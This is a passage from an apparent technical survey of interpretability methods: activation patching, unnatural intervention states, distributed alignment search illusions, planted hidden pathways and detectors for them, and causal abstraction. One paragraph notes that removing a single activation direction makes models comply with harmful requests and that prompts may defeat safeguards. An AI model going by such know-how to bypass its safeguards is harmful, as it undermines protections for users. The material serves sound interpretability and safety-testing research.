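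Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher ablates the head with the largest effect, keeps it ablated, and tests all the others again. Choosing ten heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 1,395 runs per prompt. The search can find a backup head after ablating the head that the backup replaces. It fails when redundant causes act at the same time, like two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Mueller therefore also recommends activating inactive components. In the rock example, this means starting with no rocks and adding one. Either rock breaks the bottle, so the test finds both causes.

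Gong and colleagues use a method that takes less compute, for researchers who already know part of a circuit. They measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact network, then remove the known part and measure again. Heads whose effect grows are candidate backups. The second measurement is necessary because a completely idle backup and a useless head can look identical in the intact network, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. When the known part is the three name movers, the method needs 284 runs per prompt to test the other 141 heads.

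The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network alone. This success is partly to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Other parts of circuits provide a better test. In 12 such comparisons, the method's ranking agreed with the measured amount of repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't find redundant components unless the researcher already knows at least one of them.

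Researchers can also remove a whole circuit and repeat the search that found it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that deal with animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The second search found no strong, compact replacement in any of them. The search could have missed a backup spread over many connections, but the result suggests that not every circuit has a compact replacement like the backup name movers.

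## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

Researchers ablated only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with outputs from a sentence with three new names, while the rest of the network still processed the original sentence. Probably no input produces that combination of activations. The network will compute an output whatever value a researcher gives an activation, but that output doesn't necessarily show how the network works on real inputs.

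A modified version of the earlier network illustrates this. Units A and B both still copy the input x, which is 0 or 1, but the output is now 3A + 5 × max(0, B − A).

| Run | x | A | B | 3A | 5 × max(0, B − A) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A and B are equal in every ordinary run, so the max term is zero and the output is 3A. Setting A to 0 raises the output from 3 to 5, which suggests that A normally lowers the output by 2. The measurement is correct, but it depends on the max term, which is zero on every real input.

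More careful patching would not solve the problem. Because A and B always agree, the only way to remove the confounder and separate their effects is to create a state in which they differ, and no input produces such a state.

### Impossible treatments

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* describes two ways observational data can violate positivity, the requirement that every treatment occur in every kind of case. Some combinations of patient and treatment are possible but happen to be missing, and more data may supply them. Others are impossible, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus, so the treatment's effect on that person is undefined.

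The network above never reaches the state "A is 0 while B is 1" on its own, but a patch can create it, and the result looks like any other measurement. A clinical trial doesn't have this problem, because no doctor can give an impossible treatment. An epidemiologist may notice that a combination is missing from the records, but researchers who use patching can fill in every missing combination to satisfy positivity, without knowing whether the cases they create have anything to do with the network's ordinary behaviour.

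Epidemiologists sometimes deal with a violation by keeping only the patients for whom both treatments are possible. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that this changes the estimand, because the result applies only to those patients. Researchers who accepted only network states that some input can produce would also change the question. In the example, they could no longer ask whether the output depends on A or on B.

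### How far patches move the network

The natural distribution is the range and frequency of internal states a network reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. In a strict sense, almost any steering moves the network outside this distribution. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector to a transformer's activations almost surely yields activations that no prompt produces.

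The proof uses the fact that a network with a limited context length can read only finitely many prompts. The activations these prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point lands on another only if the shift exactly equals the gap between them. When the weights start from random values, as they do in practice, the probability of this is zero, even after any finite number of training steps. The result also covers steering vectors computed from the network's own average activations. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

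An exact match is a very strict standard, however. Changing an activation in its tenth decimal place would normally also produce a state that no prompt reaches, yet it would barely affect the network. Mishra and colleagues do not determine how close steered activations can come to natural ones. A more useful test is whether an intervention leaves the region that natural activations occupy.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a simple geometric argument that patching part of an activation often does. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around (0, 0). Both (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the edge of the disc. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

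√(r² + r²) = r√2.

The patched activation is 41% further out than any natural one, although both of its numbers are natural.

Patching coordinates one at a time is guaranteed to stay inside a region of natural activations only if the region contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. A researcher can reach any such combination by starting from a natural activation and patching in the required values one by one, so if patching never leaves the region, the combination must be inside it. Among regions without holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, which excludes tilted boxes, balls and ellipsoids. When neurons rule out some of each other's values, patching them separately therefore risks leaving the region.

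The argument shows that this will eventually happen, but it doesn't show that it happens often or matters much. If natural activations filled the disc evenly, only 9.5% of randomly chosen pairs would give a point outside it. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, exchanging half of the coordinates would give a point outside the ball for almost half of all pairs, but typically by only about 1% of the radius.

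Grant and colleagues therefore also measured three common methods on real language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 100 contexts.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. They replaced 2,000 activations of the same model with the SAE's reconstructions.
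- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space behave like a chosen variable of a proposed algorithm, then patches only those directions. They compared 1,000 patched activations from a 7-billion-parameter model with natural ones.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with the natural activations that each intervention was supposed to imitate. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. Their other measures included the distance from each patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour. Some of these interventions changed the model's answers very reliably, so an intervention's success does not show that the state it created was natural.

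SAE reconstructions differ from real activations even though they are meant to reproduce them. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the Fréchet distance, which reflects differences in the average and spread of two sets of activations. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart, while reconstructions were 1.99 from real ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.60 and 6.91.

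### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and Wv = 0 for some vector v. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result, however far it moves the activation.

An unnatural combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose two numbers in an activation always rise together, so that inputs produce (1, 1) or (5, 5), and later layers use only the sign of the second number. Patching a 1 into the second place of (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which no input produces. The second number is still positive, so the output stays the same.

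Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that affects the output only in states that natural inputs do not produce, or it causes changes that the test does not detect. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which three units read an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄):

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

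The score is the sum of the three units, and the network answers "yes" if it is above zero. To turn "no" into "yes", a researcher adds the difference between the average "yes" activation and the average "no" activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| Natural: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
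| Natural: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Natural: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |

The patch succeeds on both "no" activations, but one success comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation.

The same patch can have an effect that shows up only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, "unsure", becomes more likely as the activity of unit 3 and a number c from elsewhere in the network increase. With natural activations, the network answers "unsure" only if c is above 1.25. With the patched activation, which switches on unit 3, it answers "unsure" whenever c is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with c = 0 would see the expected "yes" and miss the change.

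Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. The patch in the table is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer "yes", whichever unit is responsible, but poor evidence about how the network reaches "yes" on natural inputs. Suppose instead that a layer subtracts one number from another, and a patch adds 4 to both. The patch is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, because the difference is unchanged, but it matters for a claim about what a single weight contributes, because each term has changed by 4. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

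Harmless and pernicious interventions are difficult to tell apart automatically. The software library *reward-lens* flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, then labels them harmless if they had little effect on the output and pernicious if they had a large one. But a patch that works through the network's ordinary mechanism also has a large effect, and a patch with little effect in the contexts tested may still change the output in others.

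Distance from natural activations also doesn't reliably show whether an intervention succeeded through the right mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in models, so they knew which successful interventions relied on them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.20 and 0.62, so the wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones. A test by Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of a patch to other activations and checks whether the outputs change, scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

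Some evidence suggests that standard interventions seldom cause the kind of harm shown in the table. Liu and Chen also examined about 50,000 successful interventions in four unmodified models with up to 7 billion parameters. They reran each intervention while keeping later neurons within their ranges from natural runs that gave the same answer. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of the successes in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges.

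That is reassuring about neurons like unit 3, but the check can miss unnatural combinations of ordinary values. When Liu and Chen planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its usual range, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on those pathways. The check also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could have missed routes through attention heads or other positions.

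### Keeping interventions near natural states

The simplest precaution is to insert only activations from real runs. The inserted value is then natural, but the state as a whole may still be one the network never reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a value from the clean run may be incompatible with the corrupted context. For example, head 8.6 of the IOI circuit produces a signal to ignore "John", but if that signal is inserted into a sentence with three new names, there is no "John" for it to act on.

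Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation of a network by resampling activations. Liu and Chen describe the resampling as a way to keep tests within the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately create divergent states. Both descriptions are fair, because each inserted value comes from a real run but the combination of values usually doesn't.

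Replacing more of the network at once can reduce the mismatch, but also makes it harder to tell which component matters. Isolating a single component requires assuming that the mismatch doesn't activate a dormant circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls this assumption "pathway exclusivity" and argues that researchers should state it openly.

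Another remedy changes how DAS learns its directions. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they find natural activations with the variable values that the patched activation ĥ should have, and average them to get a target t. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t),

which is lower when ĥ is close to the target and points in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often the network, after a patch, gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts.

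They also tried the penalty in a small network that sorted artificial data into ten classes. Training DAS with the penalty alone, instead of its usual objective, reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was slightly above 99.5% either way. The directions also worked better on classes that DAS had not seen in training. Across 30 training runs, distance accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on unseen classes. This does not prove that the smaller distance caused the improvement, because the runs used three different training objectives, and the objective could affect both distance and IIA.

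The target itself may be unnatural, because the average of several natural activations may not be a natural activation. In the three-unit example, the average "yes" activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is 0, so the network would answer "no". The target also can't be computed if the network never produces natural examples with the right combination of values. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that hidden pathways may remain.

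Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 small, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on pathways they had planted from nearly all to under 5%. DAS still succeeded in 87–89% of cases. But when they barred DAS from using the directions that carried the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

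Researchers can also correct an activation after changing it. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched activation onto the region between natural ones, and report that this removes the misleading success in their three-unit example. This result shows less than it seems to, because projection also removes the success that came from unit 1, which natural inputs do use. It moves both patched activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average, which has a score of 0.

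Natural activations often lie along curves, so a point on the straight line between two of them may be far from any state the network reaches. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found such a curve in the activations of a language model whose predictions followed distributions with means from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between two parts of the curve pushed the predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

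Luo and colleagues learned the shape of the region from data by training a diffusion model, the kind that generates images by removing noise, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. To correct a steered activation, they blended it with an equal share of noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result was more typical of natural activations but kept much of the intended change. At the same steering strength, correction made the text more fluent. Activations the diffusion model generated from pure noise were also closer to real ones than SAE reconstructions were, with a Fréchet distance of 0.53 compared with 1.99 in the smaller model.

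The diffusion model processes each token separately, with no information about the surrounding text. It can turn an odd activation into one that is typical of some sentence, but not necessarily of the sentence the network is reading. The correction also makes the intervention less precise, because the diffusion model adds changes beyond the steering vector the researcher chose, and any of them may contribute to the effect. More fluent text is useful for steering, but it doesn't show that the network used its ordinary mechanism.

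### When unnatural states are legitimate

There is a good case that an intervention need not be natural. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* argues that a hypothetical intervention should be well specified but doesn't have to be feasible, unless it is meant to guide an imminent policy decision. By this standard, a patch is an excellent intervention because it specifies every number that changes.

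*Studying asphyxiation in the lab*, a paper on forensic medicine, distinguishes potential causes, which can produce an effect, from actual causes, which did produce it in a particular case. Laboratory experiments mainly provide evidence about potential causes, and their results hold only for a certain range of values of the cause and under certain background conditions. Some experiments on language models multiply a feature's activation by up to 15. If the model's answer then changes, the feature is a potential cause of the answer at that strength, but the experiment does not show whether it was an actual cause on an ordinary prompt.

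For steering, what the network can do is often what matters. An engineer who plans to add a vector every time a model runs needs to know how the model behaves with the vector added, even if no prompt could produce the same activations, because the steered states will be the model's normal states in use.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Researchers can often make a model comply with harmful requests by removing one direction from its activations. Mishra and colleagues accept this as evidence of causal control. The result matters for models whose weights are public, since anyone can alter their activations. But it does not show that a prompt could have the same effect, which matters when users can only send text. Some prompts may also defeat the model's safeguards by putting it in a different internal state, so testers have to try prompts as well.

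## Right answers through pathways the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction where intervening changes the output as predicted, even though the network does not use that direction to pass on the information being studied.

### A patch along the diagonal

Suppose a network has two units. The first is 1 if the input has some property, such as containing a plural noun, and −1 otherwise, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every input. In ordinary runs, the activation is therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the output is always 0.

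Patching along a direction changes only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from a source activation s into a target activation t gives

t + [(s − t) · v] v.

Let the source s be (1, 0), the target t be (−1, 0) and v be the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The difference s − t is (2, 0), its dot product with v is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1.

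| Part of the activation patched | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First unit | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Patching the other way, from (−1, 0) into (1, 0), along the first diagonal gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. In both cases the output follows the property of the source input, as if the diagonal normally carried that property to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected and the second dormant. The two activations differ along the diagonal because of the first unit, and the patch changes the output through the second. Patching both units completely leaves the output unchanged, because the second unit stays at 0.

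### An MLP layer that seemed to carry a signal

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) signal whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

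Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this MLP layer's 3,072 neurons that, when patched, would make the network behave as if the two names had swapped places. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on sentences with new names and wording. The table gives the average percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the network gives the wrong name the higher logit.

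| Part of the activation patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP layer's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. Removing the part of the DAS direction in the space they span eliminated most of the patch's effect, when it should have made no difference. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, by contrast, all three patches had similar effects. There, the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect where the name movers attend.

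They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even larger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the layer learned to pass on the signal.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The neurons receive the residual stream, so for any signal in it, some combination of neurons will vary with the signal but have no effect on the layer's output. The output weights can also write almost any vector into the stream, so activating some other combination of neurons would reproduce the signal. The diagonal combines these two.

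### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called their finding an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common, but see them as facts about the geometry of activations that a good method should find. They also consider the evidence from real models weak.

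One of their objections is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look bad. They use a network that Makelov and colleagues had invented, with activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals the input x. The third unit carries x to the output. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units from an input x′ makes the output

2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′,

exactly as patching the third unit does. Wu and colleagues calculated that the third unit's direction keeps only 20% of its effect without its disconnected part. The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading diagonal, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching, but in this network both directions then keep their full effect, and the test still can't distinguish them.

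This is a good reason to distrust the 13.5% figure as a diagnosis. It does not affect the −8% figure for the whole MLP layer, which was measured without splitting directions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that a network can have several correct descriptions. In the two-unit example, patching one diagonal changes the output by +1 and patching the other changes it by −1. So we could describe the network as having one direction that carries the property to the output and another that cancels it. This describes the same function in different coordinates, so no experiment could refute it.

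Makelov and colleagues concede that such cancellation is possible, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain a perfectly matched pair. Whether such pairs exist hardly affects a claim about what the MLP layer passes on, because later layers receive only the sum, which does not carry the signal.

The two groups also disagree about whether the direction in the MLP layer works. It changed the network's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues got about the same result when they repeated the experiment, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They warn that a logit difference can halve without any visible change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

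The warning is correct, but the change was much larger here. The average logit difference was about 3.5, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several components contribute to this signal, so one could matter without changing the answer by itself. Still, a researcher relying on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not have been misled here.

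In their second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the facts it gave, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This experiment is easier to criticise because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may not work for any other pair, and that the only algorithm it supports is "return the answer from the source prompt".

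Patching along the diagonal does shift the output towards the other name, which could be useful for controlling the model. The diagonal is an illusion if someone takes this effect as evidence that the MLP layer sends the name movers the positions of the names, because it does not.

### Why optimised searches find these directions

The diagonal may look like a contrived choice, but a search that rewards large effects will pick it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive this for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w be the gradient, which shows how the output responds to each unit. Then

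effect of patching the whole activation = w · Δ

effect of patching direction v = (w · v)(Δ · v)

largest effect of any single direction = ½(w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖).

The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. In the two-unit example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so the best direction is the diagonal. It has an effect of 1, whereas the whole activation has an effect of 0.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way, as the second diagonal does in the table. Such a direction is not necessarily a purer representation of the concept.

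They compared DAS with whole-activation patching in the residual stream of six models with up to 1 billion parameters, across 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect in 16,489 of them, or about 90%. In 4,300, patching the whole activation had no significant effect in the intended direction, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence. The effects of DAS in these cases were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

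The training objective accounts for most of the excess. Patching the whole activation just before the output is equivalent to switching the entire input, so the correct effect there is known exactly. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a higher probability of the intended answer, and DAS trained with it produced a median of 1.6 to 3.0 times the correct effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained DAS to match the correct effect, the median difference from that effect was 3%.

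These results also qualify the advice of Makelov and colleagues to run DAS in the residual stream. Unlike an MLP layer, the stream has no disconnected directions of that kind, but DAS can still exaggerate an effect there. Even in their successful example, the DAS direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while the whole stream removed 123.6%.

Another solution is to choose directions without looking at their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that depend on each other as little as possible. This would rule out the diagonals in the two-unit example, since the activations along them are always equal. It would allow the original two units, and patching either one correctly shows no effect.

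### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B so that they would know which successful patches relied on them. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

Each planted unit computes

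a(x) = max(0, u · z(x) − b),

where z(x) is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value that u · z(x) reached on any benchmark prompt. Every planted unit is therefore 0 on all these prompts, and the model's answers are unchanged. A patch that pushes the layer's input further than usual along u switches the unit on.

They planted 24 such units at a time and varied where the units sent their output. Some changed the logits directly. Others added to the activations of one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version, they spread the addition over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination of activations was unnatural.

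In total they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. Where there were pathways, they repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off and used the difference to assign two labels:

- A wrong-mechanism success gives the intended answer only when the pathways are on.
- A pathway-dominated success gets more than half of its logit difference from the pathways.

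Suppose the logit difference in favour of the intended answer is 4 with the pathways on. If it falls to −1 with them off, the pathways dominated and the patch would have failed without them. If it falls only to 1.5, the pathways supplied 2.5 of the 4, so they still dominated, but the patch would have succeeded without them.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen rated possible warning signs, such as a patched activation's distance from natural ones, by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, genuine successes tend to get the higher scores.

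Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). On the pronoun task, both distances had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing in every model. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking patch change the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, and weaker ones might need more conspicuous patches.

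An activation counts as unnatural in *reward-lens* if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the natural spread in each direction, is above 2. In Liu and Chen's experiments, a version of this distance had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. The threshold also seems far too low. The squared distance of natural activations averages about the number of dimensions, so an unpatched activation with 768 dimensions would typically have a distance of about 28.

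Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, measures what happens after the patch. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token across natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the patched run while holding each of those neurons within its range, one layer after another. The score is the drop in logit difference divided by the typical logit difference in natural runs. If holding the neurons lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, and 3 is typical, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

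The table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks. The last column is for a version that replaces each later layer's activation with the closest point on a flat surface through nearby natural activations before applying the ranges.

| Where the planted pathway acts | Distance to nearest natural activation | Later neurons held to their ranges | Later activations moved closer to natural ones first |
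|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, all within their ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are unsurprising. A new planted unit is 0 in every natural run, so holding it to its natural range switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these rows as a basic check that the detector works.

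The last row is the most important test because it requires detecting an unnatural combination of values. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but are never both high on natural inputs. If a patch sets both to 1, the basic detector changes nothing because each value is within its range. The version in the last column did better on such pathways in most cases, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

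Results for single configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more trustworthy.

### DAS prefers the easier route

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes were pathway-dominated in every model except those whose planted pathways kept all neurons within their ranges. The optimiser could have used the model's own mechanism, but the planted shortcut was usually easier to use.

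On the grammar task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 small to a strong natural signal, which leaves little for DAS to gain from other pathways. The increase across models could be due to size, but four models from three families are too few to tell.

Training DAS on a clean model gives only partial protection. Liu and Chen also tested directions that DAS had learned before they planted anything in the model. When they applied these directions at up to four times the normal strength, 31–77% of the successes on the pronoun task were pathway-dominated.

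A further test excluded from the search the direction DAS had found in the clean model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. If the real signal lies in those directions, the restricted search should fail. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded in 8–26% of cases, and 76–100% of these successes were pathway-dominated. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the network's own mechanism. But the pathways were strong by design, so these percentages indicate how DAS behaves when a convenient shortcut exists and don't measure how common such shortcuts are.

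### How common is the problem?

Liu and Chen ran the same detector on four unmodified models, adding the IOI task for three of them. They counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges contributed more than a typical logit difference. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

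They then repeated the restricted search with fewer directions barred. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the clean DAS direction and the most variable direction barred, the search succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and none of the successes was suspect. This is probably because the genuine signal extends over more directions than the search had to avoid.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task were suspect when Liu and Chen barred one of the most variable directions, and 47 of 155 when they barred four, or about 30% each time. The share was 12–14% on the pronoun task and zero on the IOI task. In every suspect case, the patch was at the last token and pushed neurons that are active on natural inputs beyond their ranges.

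This is the best evidence so far for hidden pathways in an unmodified model, but it is limited. The restricted search on the grammar task succeeded in only 6% of attempts, so the suspect cases were about 2% of all attempts. Liu and Chen call them candidates because holding neurons to their ranges can cause later layers to respond, which exaggerates how much the answer depended on those neurons. Few researchers would run such a search except as a test. But someone who used its success to argue that a concept extends beyond its main direction could be badly misled.

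The low figures for standard interventions don't put an upper limit on the problem either. With planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their ranges, but it missed nearly all of those that relied on unnatural combinations of neuron values. Even if 30% of all successes in an ordinary model relied on such combinations, a check that caught 2.6% of them would flag fewer than 0.8% of all successes.

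The detector also does not account for attention, which may be the more serious gap. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all attention patterns after the patched position and layer, the total excess of DAS over whole-activation patching fell by 58%. In one example from a small Qwen model, DAS patched a direction at the verb of a film review, which made the last word attend more strongly to that verb. This moved the answer 86% as far as switching the entire review did, while patching the whole activation moved it 9% as far.

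Researchers can make that comparison for any direction with one additional patched run per prompt pair. It involves no training, so no objective can inflate the result. If patching the whole activation has little effect, that is a good reason to doubt that the network uses the direction to pass on the concept, although the activation could still contain two real signals that cancel.

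## Several explanations that pass the same tests

An intervention shows how an output depends on an activation. People who want to understand a network usually also want an algorithm in familiar terms, such as "find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other", and want to know where in the network each step happens. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the algorithm predicts in advance.

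### Testing an algorithm with patches

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if the two results are the same.

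The following network, simplified from one of theirs, does the task for objects coded as 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

It answers "yes" if y is 0. In the proposed explanation, h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, which is "match" when both are 0, and h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂ in the same way.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

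τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene.

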